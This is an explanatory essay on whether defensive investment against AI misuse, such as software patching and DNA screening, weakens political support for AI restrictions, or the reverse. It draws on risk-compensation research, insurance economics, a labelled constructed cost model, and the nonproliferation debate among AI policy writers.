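# Risk compensation between defensive investment and political support for AI restrictions

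## Hardening, restrictions and the two worries about combining them

Societies can lower the danger from artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad ways. Hardening is investment that makes an attack less likely to succeed, or less harmful when it does, whatever tools the attacker has. Examples include patching software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting deepfakes. Restriction is a rule or practice that limits who may build, release or use an AI capability, such as a license requirement for developers, a cap on the computing power used to train a model, or a policy of giving access only to approved customers.

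A government can invest in defense and restrict AI at the same time, but each may weaken support for the other. People who see a strong defense may stop asking for restrictions, and people who see strict restrictions may stop paying for defense. Much of the evidence comes from road safety, flood protection and climate policy, where the same worry comes up.

### Where each measure acts

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from a new capability to its damage into five steps: development, diffusion (users gain access), use, initial harm and wider impact. In the paper's running example, a criminal uses a language model to automate spear phishing (fraudulent email tailored to its recipient). The initial harm occurs when the criminal gets into an arms manufacturer's files, and the wider impact follows when a foreign state buys them.

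Restrictions act on development and diffusion. Bernardi and colleagues call measures at later steps adaptation, and sort them into avoidance (making harmful use harder or costlier), defense (keeping the use from succeeding) and remedy (limiting the damage afterwards). Hardening covers most of these measures. One exception is a criminal penalty for election interference, which counts as avoidance in their scheme but does not harden any target.

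Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, combined restriction and hardening in a single computer security program. In April 2026, it announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a strong ability to find security flaws. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported the same day that a small set of partners got access instead, through Project Glasswing, to find and fix flaws before such capabilities spread. Withholding the model limits its diffusion. A patch acts later, between an attacker's attempt and a successful break-in, and it also works against attackers who use a rival model or no AI at all.

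The biological case is similar. A developer can remove knowledge of virology from a model through further training, or block questions and answers on the subject. Bernardi and colleagues point out that these restrictions may also hinder students and scientists who want to fight disease. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recommend hardening measures, including better screening of synthetic biology orders. An attacker with good instructions from a chatbot still needs materials, and screening can stop the attack at that stage. Screening limits the DNA that customers may buy without restricting AI capabilities.

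One example from synthetic media is a fake video of a candidate shortly before an election. The developer of a video generator can offer it only as an online service, widen access in stages and cut off customers who break the terms. These steps act at the diffusion stage. Social media platforms can use detection tools and label the fakes they find, and camera makers can attach a record of origin to genuine footage. Those steps act after someone has made the fake and before voters believe it. Watermarks belong to both groups, because the developer builds the mark into the generator's output but it helps only if someone downstream checks for it.

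### Risk compensation and its neighbors

Risk compensation occurs when a safety measure prompts a change in behavior or policy that cancels some or all of the measure's benefit. Face masks are one example. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in Paris in 2021 in which experimenters asked pedestrians for directions, with and without a surgical mask. Over more than 4,500 encounters, pedestrians stood between 1 and 4 centimeters closer when the experimenter wore a mask. In a virtual-reality experiment with 64 participants, the distance shrank by 12 to 18 percent. Participants who thought the mask made no difference to contagion showed no credible change in distance, which suggests that perceived risk explains the effect.

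The amount of compensation matters as much as its existence. Aranguren and colleagues put their results into a model of contagion and chose assumptions that favored full compensation. They assumed that a mask only halves the risk and that people move 15 centimeters closer because of it. Even then, the shorter distance never cancelled the mask's protection.

Moral hazard means taking less care because someone or something else will bear or reduce the loss. The term comes from nineteenth-century insurance. *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback* (Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an owner who has no intention of burning down a building but, because it is insured, declines to install expensive fire protection.

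Lulling is a fall in vigilance or defensive effort caused by the reassurance of a safeguard or treaty. *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* recounts that early in the pandemic, some people feared face coverings would create a "false sense of security" and that wearers would wash their hands less. A lulled person may simply stop paying attention, without deciding to take a risk.

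Crowding out occurs when one measure lowers support for another, and crowding in when it raises that support. Both terms describe a result, whatever its cause. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* calls "moral hazard" a misnomer for the fear that talk of cooling the planet artificially will weaken efforts to cut emissions, and prefers "crowding out". Whether a measure raises or lowers support for another is an empirical question. Jebari and colleagues observe that a sea wall may make people more willing to pollute, or may remind them daily of climate change and so encourage them to cut their emissions.

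### The worry that defense weakens restrictions

Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. People can see the defense, or at least hear about it.
2. The defense lowers the risk that they perceive from AI.
3. Because they perceive less risk, they support restrictions less.
4. The fall in support changes policy: a legislature repeals a rule, weakens it or never passes it.
5. The change in policy costs more safety than the defense added.

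The argument fails if any one of its steps fails. The mask experiments offer evidence on whether a visible safeguard lowers perceived risk and whether lower perceived risk makes people less cautious, but not on whether either affects policy. A pedestrian sees the mask, judges the risk and chooses how much distance to keep, all within seconds. With AI, an engineer installs the patch, a voter reads about it, and a legislator who may not have read about it decides on the license, so the effect can weaken between one person and the next.

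The assumption that people can see defensive work is most plausible in computer security. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported nearly 1,100 Microsoft security fixes for November 2026 and more than 5,100 for the year, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. But visible effort is a poor measure of protection. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that by May 2026 the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch.

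Later counts still show a wide gap between flaws found and flaws fixed. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) showed 37,966 candidate findings, of which 5,087 had gone to the software's maintainers. They had patched 629, about one in eight of those reported. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that the security firm VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes. Both figures probably understate the hardening. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that outsiders can measure only the open-source work, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own products without adding to the public list.

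A voter who mistakes 38,000 findings for 38,000 repairs will think the danger has fallen much further than it has. If that voter then stops supporting restrictions, the loss of safety could easily exceed the gain from the repairs. Another voter may be alarmed instead, because Anthropic announced its defensive program with the news that the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. That alarm could raise support for restrictions. The patch counts alone do not show which reaction is more common.

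The final premise is demanding, because compensation that cancels a third of the benefit still leaves society safer than before. Whether a partial loosening is sensible or excessive depends on what the defense achieves. Jebari and colleagues add that policymakers partly control the size of the effect. An insurer can only price in its customers' carelessness, whereas a government that builds a sea wall can also pass measures to limit emissions. By the same reasoning, a legislature could fund patching and renew a licensing rule in one bill.

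### The worry that restrictions weaken defense

The reverse argument starts from the restriction:

1. People know that the restriction exists.
2. They conclude that attackers cannot get the dangerous capability, or will not get it soon.
3. Because they feel safer, they see less need for hardening.
4. Defense suffers: hospitals postpone upgrades, and legislatures leave screening without funds.
5. The neglect costs more safety than the restriction added.

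Timing matters more in this direction because weak defenses may cause little harm, and may go unnoticed, while the restriction holds. The harm comes when the capability spreads anyway through theft, a leak or a cheaper way to train models. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if a society relies on keeping AI out of the wrong hands, the damage "will be that much greater when the dam eventually breaks."

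However, they suspect that governments neglect defense because hardening is difficult to organize, an explanation that does not depend on complacency. Hardening requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while an order to a few AI companies requires only the executive branch and has a certain moral appeal. If they are right, a country could have strict rules and poor defenses even if the rules made nobody complacent, and repealing the rules would not improve its defenses. To support the worry, a researcher would have to show that defensive effort fell, or grew more slowly, because of the restriction.

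The design of Project Glasswing suggests the opposite effect. Anthropic presented the limit on access as a way to give the software industry time to prepare, so the restriction came with a reason to harden quickly. Describing a restriction as temporary may encourage investment in defense, while describing it as a solution would encourage complacency. But one company's program is weak evidence for a general rule, and the slow pace of patching shows that extra time does not guarantee repairs.

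### Who can compensate

"Society" does not compensate; particular people do, and what counts as evidence differs among them.

Voters can withdraw support from a restriction or from spending on defense. Researchers can detect this in surveys and experiments by telling only some respondents about a new safeguard. But respondents give up nothing by stating an opinion in a survey, and many opinions never affect a law.

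Legislators can repeal a rule, let it lapse or write an exemption into it. Their votes and speeches are on record, which makes their behavior easier to study, but they also answer to a party, donors and local employers. A legislator who cites better defenses in a speech may therefore be acting for other reasons. Legislators also bear little of the loss personally, so findings about people who protect their own bodies apply least well to them.

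AI developers can loosen restrictions without a change in the law. A company that withholds a model until its partners have patched their software may then release it, or release a more capable one. Evidence of such loosening comes from developers' release decisions and written safety policies, and they often control what outsiders see of both.

Owners of targets include hospitals, power companies, software firms and public agencies. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, assigns the work of building resilience more widely, to individuals, firms, infrastructure operators and every level of government. An owner can respond to a restriction by postponing an upgrade, or to a new defense by putting more valuable systems online. Researchers can look for these responses by measuring spending, patching speed and exposure. Owners resemble the insured builder and the pedestrian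 more closely than legislators do, because owners bear part of the loss. Patients or customers also bear part of it, which gives owners a reason to take too little care with or without a restriction.

### Budget competition and lobbying

Two other processes can produce the same pattern of more defense and weaker restrictions. One is competition for a fixed budget. Suppose an agency cancels its plan to inspect AI developers so that it can pay for staff to help hospitals secure their networks, but nobody at the agency thinks AI is less dangerous than before. This is not risk compensation, because perceived risk hasn't changed. A larger budget would restore the inspections, but it wouldn't if the agency had come to think them unnecessary. Legislative time is also limited, perhaps more so than money, since many restrictions put most of their cost on companies and little on the treasury.

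Lobbying is harder to separate. A company that has fought licensing for years will cite any new defense as a reason to drop the licensing requirement. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* predicts that vested interests will use geoengineering as an excuse in the same way. Jebari and colleagues, following earlier work on climate policy, write that one remedy can deter another through individual behavior, the way people frame the options, and entrenched economic and political interests. All three count equally for someone who cares only about total emissions, but someone who wants to know whether defense changes minds must treat lobbyists separately, because they opposed the restriction before the defense existed and would have found another argument without it.

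The lobbyist's audience may still compensate. If a legislator favored licensing until a company's representative pointed to the year's patches, then the defense lowered the legislator's perception of risk and the restriction lost a vote as a result, even though the legislator heard about the patches from a lobbyist. To distinguish people who changed their minds from those who opposed the restriction all along, a researcher needs to know their positions before the defense appeared. A single survey taken afterward would count both groups as opponents.

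## When a better defense justifies looser restrictions, and when the loosening goes too far

A legislator who stops supporting a licensing rule after a year of successful patching may be right to do so. Restrictions delay useful products, keep researchers from tools they need and take up regulators' time. If patches have removed part of the danger, the rule prevents less harm than it used to while these drawbacks stay the same, so it may no longer be justified even if it was before.

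Economists reason about drivers in the same way. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, imagines airbags that reduce the risk of injury in an accident by 25 percent. If drivers respond by going faster, deaths fall by less than 25 percent. Vrolix calls this "not irrational", because speed has become less dangerous and drivers value a shorter trip. The economist David Henderson described the reverse case on Econlib in 2023. When his daughter wanted to unbuckle her seat belt to reach a book in the back of the car, he agreed, but slowed from at least 65 miles an hour to 55 and watched the road more closely while she was unbuckled.

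Rational offsetting means loosening one safeguard by the amount that correct beliefs about another safeguard justify, while excessive compensation means loosening it by more than the other safeguard's true effect justifies. Researchers cannot tell which has happened from a poll that shows falling support for a restriction. They need to estimate how much harm the defense prevents and how much of a burden the restriction imposes.

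### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented and describe no real policy. Suppose that AI would cause 100 units of harm a year if nobody did anything about it. Restrictions stop a share r of that harm, and defenses stop a share d of the rest:

harm = 100(1 − r)(1 − d)

Restrictions that stop a share r of the harm cost 100r², so each further reduction in harm costs more than the last. Stopping a tenth of the harm costs 1 unit, stopping half costs 25, and stopping all of it costs 100. The example leaves out the cost of the defense.

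The best policy minimizes the sum of harm and restriction cost. As restrictions tighten, harm falls at a rate of 100(1 − d) and restriction cost rises at a rate of 200r. The sum is lowest where these rates are equal, at r = (1 − d)/2, so a better defense lowers the best level of restriction.

With no defense, the best r is 0.5. Harm is 50, restrictions cost 25 and the total is 75. If a defense stops 40 percent of the remaining harm (d = 0.4) and restrictions stay as they are, harm falls to 30 and the total to 55. But the best r is now 0.3, where harm is 42, restrictions cost 9 and the total is 51.

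Harm falls by only 8 units instead of the expected 20, so society loses 60 percent of the expected safety gain. It is still better off, because loosening the restrictions adds 12 units of harm but saves 16 units of restriction cost. The remaining 42 units of harm are the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after all safeguards have had their actual effect.

A large offset can therefore be justified. In this example, society should give back a share 1 − d of the expected gain, where d is the share of harm the defense stops. That is 90 percent of the gain for a defense that stops 10 percent of the harm, but only 20 percent for one that stops 80 percent.

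### False beliefs and three tests

The calculation so far assumes that people know how well the defense works. Suppose instead that d is 0.4 but people believe it is 0.8, perhaps because they mistook a count of discovered software flaws for a count of repairs. They loosen restrictions until r is 0.1. Harm rises to 54, more than before the defense existed. The total is 55, still below the original 75, because restrictions now add only 1 to it.

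If d is only 0.1 and people believe it is 0.8, they again choose an r of 0.1. Harm is then 81 and the total is 82, so society would have been better off if nobody had built the defense.

| Situation | r | Harm | Restriction cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| d = 0.4, restrictions unchanged | 0.5 | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| d = 0.4, people know it | 0.3 | 42 | 9 | 51 |
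| d = 0.4, people believe 0.8 | 0.1 | 54 | 1 | 55 |
| d = 0.1, people believe 0.8 | 0.1 | 81 | 1 | 82 |

Someone who says that the loosening "went too far" could mean any of these:

- **Optimum test:** restrictions are looser than the true effect of the defense justifies.
- **Harm test:** there is more harm than before the defense.
- **Total-cost test:** harm and restriction cost together are higher than before the defense.

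Of the three tests, only the optimum test determines whether compensation is excessive. If d is 0.4 but people believe it is 0.8, the policy fails the optimum and harm tests but passes the total-cost test. If d is 0.1 and people still believe it is 0.8, the policy fails all three.

The most dangerous defenses are weak ones that people believe are strong. If d is 0.4, harm rises above its old level only when people believe d is more than two thirds, but if d is 0.1, believing it is 0.12 is enough. A defense that actually stops more than a quarter of the harm can't leave this society worse off overall, however much people overrate it, because the total would stay below 75 even if they abolished every restriction.

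Vrolix describes a stricter rule, from a model by the traffic researcher Klebelsberg. Klebelsberg distinguished objective safety, which is how safe people are, from subjective safety, which is how safe they feel. In his model, a rise in subjective safety reduces traffic safety unless objective safety rises at least in proportion. The constructed example gives nearly the same answer for a weak defense, but people can overestimate a stronger one somewhat without harm rising. If they believe that a defense of 0.4 is 0.6, harm still falls slightly, from 50 to 48.

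Voters can also underrate a defense. If they never hear about a defense of 0.4, they leave r at 0.5 and the total is 55, the same as when they overrate the defense at 0.8. But harm is 30 in the first case and 54 in the second. Someone who counts only the victims will therefore much prefer that voters don't notice the defense, while someone who also counts the burden of restrictions will consider the two mistakes equally bad.

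### Whether harm can rise when beliefs are correct

In the constructed example, harm never rises as long as people judge the defense correctly. The economics of accidents shows that this result depends on the assumptions. *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety Regulations* (Hause, 2006) models a potential victim who responds to a safety policy by taking less care. *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Food Safety Policies* (Nganje, Miljkovic and colleagues, 2007) gives the expected loss in such a model as π(y)L(x), where x is the level of the safety policy, y is what the victim spends on precaution, π is the probability of an accident and L is the loss if one happens. The victim chooses y to minimize the sum of expected loss and precaution spending, π(y)L(x) + y.

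A stricter policy reduces L, so the victim spends less on precaution because it is less worthwhile. How much less depends on how quickly the returns to precaution diminish. For example, let the probability of an accident be 1/(1 + y), and let the policy reduce the loss from 100 to 81. If precaution stayed the same, the expected loss would fall from 10 to 8.1. It falls only to 9 because the victim cuts back on precaution, which offsets about half of the reduction. If each extra unit of precaution instead cuts the probability by the same percentage, the expected loss does not fall at all.

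Hause measures this marginal offset with a single parameter, the "coefficient of diminishing returns", and derives the exact conditions under which the offset exceeds the policy's direct effect. Under those conditions, expected losses rise even though the victim has made no mistake. The victim still benefits because the savings on precaution exceed the added expected loss.

Hause also finds that stronger risk aversion increases the relative size of the offset. This is probably because risk-averse people take so much care out of fear of a severe loss, and a policy that makes losses less severe removes much of that motive. By analogy, a public that is very afraid of AI might loosen restrictions more in response to a good defense than a calmer public would.

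Neill (1993), in *A Theoretic Reappraisal of the Offsetting Behavior Hypothesis*, concludes more reassuringly that the way precaution affects the probability of an accident may guarantee that safety regulation lowers accident rates. If so, a forecaster can predict the direction of the effect without knowing in detail how consumers behave. Neill's result is compatible with Hause's, because each holds only under certain conditions. A government can't use either result alone to predict what share of the benefit from AI defenses people will give back, because that depends on the particular defense.

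Complete repeal is also never the best policy in the constructed example, because very light restrictions cost almost nothing. Real restrictions often have a fixed cost, which can make repeal the better choice. In a 2012 paper excerpted in The Incidental Economist's *How many self insure?*, Isaac Ehrlich and Yong Yin point out that people who can protect themselves well enough may buy no insurance at all, which economists call a corner solution. Suppose that a licensing agency costs 10 units a year, however few licenses it requires. With d at 0.4, the best policy that keeps the agency has a total of 61. Abolishing the agency and its rules has a total of 60, all of it harm. Abolition is therefore slightly better, even though harm rises from 50 to 60. A rise in harm after a repeal does not prove that anyone overestimated the defense.

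### Where the example's assumptions fail

#### Very large and irreversible losses

In the example, harm and restriction cost are on similar scales. If the harm without safeguards is 1,000 units instead of 100, and restrictions cost the same as before, the best policy is to restrict fully until the defense stops more than 80 percent of the harm, so a defense that stops 40 percent would justify no loosening. As the possible loss grows without limit, the defense must be nearly perfect to justify any loosening under the formula.

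Irreversible losses also make it harder to learn from mistakes. A society that believes d is 0.8 when it is 0.4 expects harm of 18 and suffers 54. Officials will soon notice the gap and can tighten the rules if the harm consists of frequent data thefts, but if it consists of one engineered pandemic, they may not learn that the defense was weak until it fails.

In the constructed example, a defense that is equally likely to stop none or 80 percent of the harm justifies the same restrictions as one that certainly stops 40 percent, because only the average estimate matters. If losses are irreversible, however, a government has a reason to keep restrictions tighter than the average estimate suggests until testing shows which estimate is right.

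#### Defenses that cover only some of the threats

A restriction on access to a powerful model can limit cyberattacks, biological attacks and fraud at the same time, while a software patch helps only against cyberattacks. Suppose cyberattacks and biological attacks each cause 50 of the 100 units of harm, and a defense stops 40 percent of the cyberattacks and nothing else. The defense then prevents 20 percent of the total harm, and the best r is 0.4. A legislature that assumes the defense prevents 40 percent of all harm will choose an r of 0.3. Harm then rises from 50 units before the defense to 56, even though the published figure for cyberattacks was accurate.

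Nganje and colleagues suspect that American consumers made this kind of mistake about meat. In 1996 the government made hazard controls mandatory for meat and poultry processors but left them optional for shops. Measured levels of several pathogens then fell, with *Listeria* down 32 percent and the dangerous *E. coli* O157 down 29 percent, yet the number of outbreaks trended upward. Consumers who heard that meat had become safer may have assumed that this applied all the way to their kitchens, and cooked it less carefully. The trends are weak evidence on their own, because Nganje and colleagues also list other possible causes, such as plant standards that were too loose and the lack of mandatory controls in shops.

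#### Restrictions that take years to rebuild

In the example, society can change r at any time, but in practice attackers may find a way around a defense faster than a legislature can pass a new law. Suppose that a defense of 0.4 lasts two years and then drops to 0.1, and that a legislature that has loosened r to 0.3 needs three years after the drop to tighten it. Compared with leaving r at 0.5 throughout, loosening saves 4 units in each of the first two years and loses 2 units in each of the next three, for a net gain of 2 units. If tightening takes five years instead, loosening leads to a net loss of 2 units.

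The delay in restoring a restriction is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't always outweigh the savings from loosening it. A legislature can shorten the delay by suspending a rule instead of repealing it, and by keeping the staff who would enforce it. Some decisions can't be reversed at all, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), because the developer cannot recall the copies.

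#### Costs and harms that fall on different people

The totals of 75 and 51 combine losses to different groups. AI companies and their customers bear much of the cost of restrictions, while victims of attacks, such as patients whose hospital loses its records, bear the harm. When people correctly judge that d is 0.4, both groups gain, because restriction costs fall by 16 and harm falls by 8. When people overrate the same defense at 0.8, restriction costs fall by 24 but harm rises by 4. The policy still passes the total-cost test, but victims of attacks are worse off than before the defense.

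Henderson argues that faster driving is a benefit because it saves time, so deaths and injuries alone do not measure the value of a safety rule. That argument is strongest when the driver bears the added risk, because a pedestrian is exposed to the risk without saving any time.

Hoy and Polborn (2014), in *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities*, turn this point into a general condition. In their model, each person's welfare depends on that person's own care, the average care of everyone else and the safety technology. The effect of better technology on welfare is then:

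direct gain + (benefit from others' care × change in others' care)

If nobody's care affects anyone else, the second term is zero and better technology always raises welfare. If care protects others and the technology makes everyone less careful, the second term is negative. It can outweigh the direct gain and leave everyone worse off, even though each person responded sensibly and had correct beliefs.

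Countries could face the same problem with AI. A country with well-defended networks may have good reasons of its own to drop limits on a model that attackers then use against countries with older systems. If every country reasons this way, restrictions may end up looser than any of them would want. The problem would remain even if each government judged its own defenses correctly, because none would be counting the harm to people abroad.

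The example also assumes that the threat stays at 100 units. Developers may respond to added safety by releasing more capable systems, as they do in a model by the economist Philip Trammell, and this would increase the threat.

### When each measure makes the other more valuable

Two measures are substitutes if more of one lowers the value of adding the other, and complements if it raises that value. In the constructed example, restrictions and defenses are substitutes by assumption, because tightening restrictions prevents harm at a rate of 100(1 − d), which falls as the defense improves. If they are complements, a better defense is a reason to tighten restrictions, and a voter who responds by opposing restrictions has moved in the wrong direction.

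*Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972), the classic analysis from insurance, distinguishes self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller, from self-protection, which makes a loss less likely. A sprinkler system is self-insurance against fire, and safe wiring is self-protection. *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice* (Courbage, 2001) summarizes the 1972 paper as showing that market insurance is a substitute for self-insurance but could be a complement to self-protection.

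The blog Healthcare Economist explains why, using a model in which the fair price of insurance is p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of a loss. A homeowner who cuts p from 0.2 to 0.1 by rewiring the house lowers that price from 0.25 to about 0.11. Insurance rewards this precaution if the insurer can see the wiring and adjusts the premium. If the insurer can't see it, the premium stays the same, and insurance usually discourages self-protection through moral hazard.

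Restrictions involve no compensation payments, so these results do not apply to them directly, but the role of monitoring suggests a way to design them. A legislature could relax a license requirement only when independent testers confirm that hospitals and power companies have installed their patches. Developers that want looser rules would then have a reason to help pay for the patching. The restriction would also depend more on the true value of d than on what people believe it to be.

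Ehrlich and Becker's result on self-insurance assumes that an accident causes a loss of one fixed size. Bourgeon and Picard (2026), in *Self-insurance and market insurance substitutability*, allow for losses of many sizes and find that self-insurance and market insurance may instead be complements if self-insurance does little about the largest losses and insurers charge much more than they expect to pay out. The comparison with AI is loose, but a defense that stops many small attacks could similarly leave intact the case for restrictions against rare, very large ones.

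Governments may also choose a poor balance between restriction and defense, so a country's existing balance shouldn't be assumed to be the best one. *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity* extends the analysis to countries that have no market insurance for their security, and finds that they tend to misallocate resources.

Hoy and Polborn show that the same difference exists among safety devices. A device that reduces the size of a loss, such as an airbag, always lowers the level of care that is best for the individual, but one that reduces the probability of a loss can raise or lower it. Better brakes may make attention more worthwhile by making an attentive driver more effective, whereas a drowsiness alarm partly replaces the rest that a careful driver would have taken.

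Restrictions and defenses can complement each other when a restriction gives defenders time. Suppose a software system has 100 flaws, and attackers will get a model that can find all of them. They will get it after two months without a restriction, or after eight months with one. If engineers fix 5 flaws a month, the restriction raises the number fixed before attackers get the model from 10 to 40. If they fix 10 a month, it raises the number from 20 to 80. Doubling the patching rate therefore doubles the extra repairs the delay allows, from 30 to 60. With no patching, the delay only postpones the attacks.

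AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. Extending this buffer through a restriction helps only if engineers need the extra time. If they can fix 50 flaws a month and would finish within two months even without a restriction, the delay adds nothing. Faster patching can therefore strengthen the case for a restriction at first and later remove it.

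A restriction can also help by keeping the number of attacks within defenders' capacity. Suppose a security team faces 100 attacks a month and stops only 20, because it spends most of its time sorting alarms. A restriction halves the number of attacks, and the team now stops 45 of the 50. Successful attacks fall from 80 to 5, so the restriction prevents 75, compared with 50 if there were no team. But if the team stopped 40 percent of attacks regardless of how many there were, the restriction would prevent only 30, and the two measures would be substitutes again. To know which case applies, a regulator would have to measure how the team performs under heavier and lighter loads.

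## Arguments for defense instead of restrictions, alongside them, or after them

Nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy, means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to people who would misuse it. It is a demanding kind of restriction, because it has to hold for as long as the capability remains dangerous. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, breaks the usual argument for applying it to AI into five steps:

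1. AI is advancing quickly, including in coding and scientific research.
2. Advanced systems could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon.
3. Enough people want to cause such harm that some of them will try.
4. Society can't yet reliably prevent these attacks, and a single one could kill thousands or millions of people.
5. The only way to manage the danger is to prevent wide access to the models.

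Toner accepts the first four steps of the argument but thinks the conclusion is probably wrong. Other writers on the subject also take misuse seriously. They disagree mainly about how long a restriction can remain effective and how well defenders can keep up.

### The case for nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defends the conclusion that Toner doubts. It begins with Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The paper argues that a similar group guided by AI could do far more damage.

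They also argue that attackers have the advantage in biology and critical infrastructure. An engineered virus copies itself while scientists are looking for a treatment. Infrastructure owners may leave software unpatched for years or decades, because a plant can't stop running for an update, the developer has gone out of business, or other equipment works only with the old version. The owner has to find every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. Software that gets frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, is less exposed.

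Hendrycks and colleagues turn this into a rule for dual-use technology, which people can use for both protection and harm. If it favors defenders, it should spread widely. If it favors attackers and could cause a catastrophe, governments should limit its spread. If it favors attackers but the harm would stay local, they consider the right policy debatable.

They would apply limits at several points:

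- **Chips:** sellers of high-end AI chips would need a license that identifies the buyer and any planned transfer. Firmware could also make a chip shut down if someone moved it to an unauthorized country.
- **Model weights:** developers would protect these against terrorists and disloyal employees. States would agree never to publish the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist.
- **Public services:** AI companies would block dangerous requests but give verified researchers access. Governments would test these safeguards.

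The law would presume developers partly responsible if someone used their systems to cause significant harm. Developers would not need a license, because best practices change too fast for most agencies to follow. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect developers to keep their weights from the most capable governments. They think trying to do so could take years and would drive away many foreign researchers.

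The rule permits rational offsetting, because a technology that came to favor defenders would no longer need limits. But if attackers have a lasting advantage in biology and infrastructure, a legislature that drops limits after a few good years of patching has compensated too much. Hendrycks and colleagues think the "hands-off" camp makes a similar mistake. Its members want companies to keep publishing the weights of advanced models because they believe AI favors defenders.

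However, some of the attackers' advantage comes from neglect. A water company can replace software whose developer has gone out of business, if someone pays for it, but a virus's head start over a vaccine is much harder to remove. The argument for lasting limits is therefore stronger in biology than in computer security.

### How long a restriction can hold

In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nonproliferation is much less suited to AI than to nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was enforceable only because bombs depend on enriched uranium. They see no such physical bottleneck for AI. The core techniques are well known, and adversaries, especially states, can match the most advanced models within months.

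Hendrycks and colleagues consider chips the equivalent of uranium. They cite a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing power behind a model and its scores on standard benchmarks, and conclude that a group without chips can't make much progress.

Toner's distinction between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets explains much of this disagreement. A policy with a *frontier target* applies to whichever systems are the most advanced at the time. These keep getting more expensive to train, so few organizations can build them and officials can keep track of those that do. A policy with a *fixed-capability target* applies to a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make smallpox. Reaching that level may be very expensive at first, but the cost then falls quickly. Chip controls can therefore affect who builds next year's best model without keeping this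 year's capabilities scarce. Misuse is a fixed-capability problem because a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough for the task.

The cost of training a model to a given level of performance can fall quickly. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training the language model GPT-3 in 2020 took at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. If the price kept falling at that rate, it would reach $4,600 after another four years, although one company's claim is a weak basis for a forecast. Bernardi and colleagues conclude that rules tied to an absolute level of capability would cover more and more small developers, and perhaps eventually private citizens. Rules tied to relative performance may remain workable.

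Legal thresholds can become outdated for the same reason. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gives the example of SB-1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterward, DeepSeek v3 reached what Buterin calls state-of-the-art quality for $6 million.

Toner illustrates where a fixed-capability target leads by imagining that bombs needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a similar escalation with AI. Governments would have to restrict models with published weights, then online access to capable models, and might soon control what research people can share. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of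 nonproliferation to say in advance where they would stop.

Kapoor and Narayanan also point to past American limits on encryption. The federal government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed requiring that it have access to private communications, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and the executive branch later undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. This is a good example of a restriction that would have done a lot of harm had it lasted, but it doesn't show that restrictions usually fail. They themselves note that Americans accepted wider federal surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

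Estimates of how long a restriction can last differ partly because they measure different things. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most. Toner writes that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later, and Buterin allows five years for the move from supercomputer to laptop. Attackers who can rent servers don't have to wait until a model runs on a laptop, so the estimate of a few months matters more for well-funded groups.

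Kapoor and Narayanan's position amounts to rational offsetting. They hold that a precautionary restriction needs a stronger justification when a less restrictive alternative is available, and their main example of an alternative is investing in resilience. Better defenses therefore weaken the case for restriction. Conversely, they argue that policymakers who fail to invest in resilience may "be forced to take extraordinary actions" that are more onerous and less effective.

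### Whether defenders can keep up

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience because, like the patches discussed earlier, it works regardless of where a threat comes from. Their examples include bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report software flaws. Nonproliferation, by contrast, depends on a single barrier that a cheaper training method could break.

Their best evidence is the history of automated tools for finding software flaws. For years, programs called fuzzers have searched for flaws on a scale no human could match, by bombarding software with unusual inputs until something breaks. Anyone, including criminals, could download them. Defenders still made them a core part of their work, and had the advantage of deeper access to the systems they were testing.

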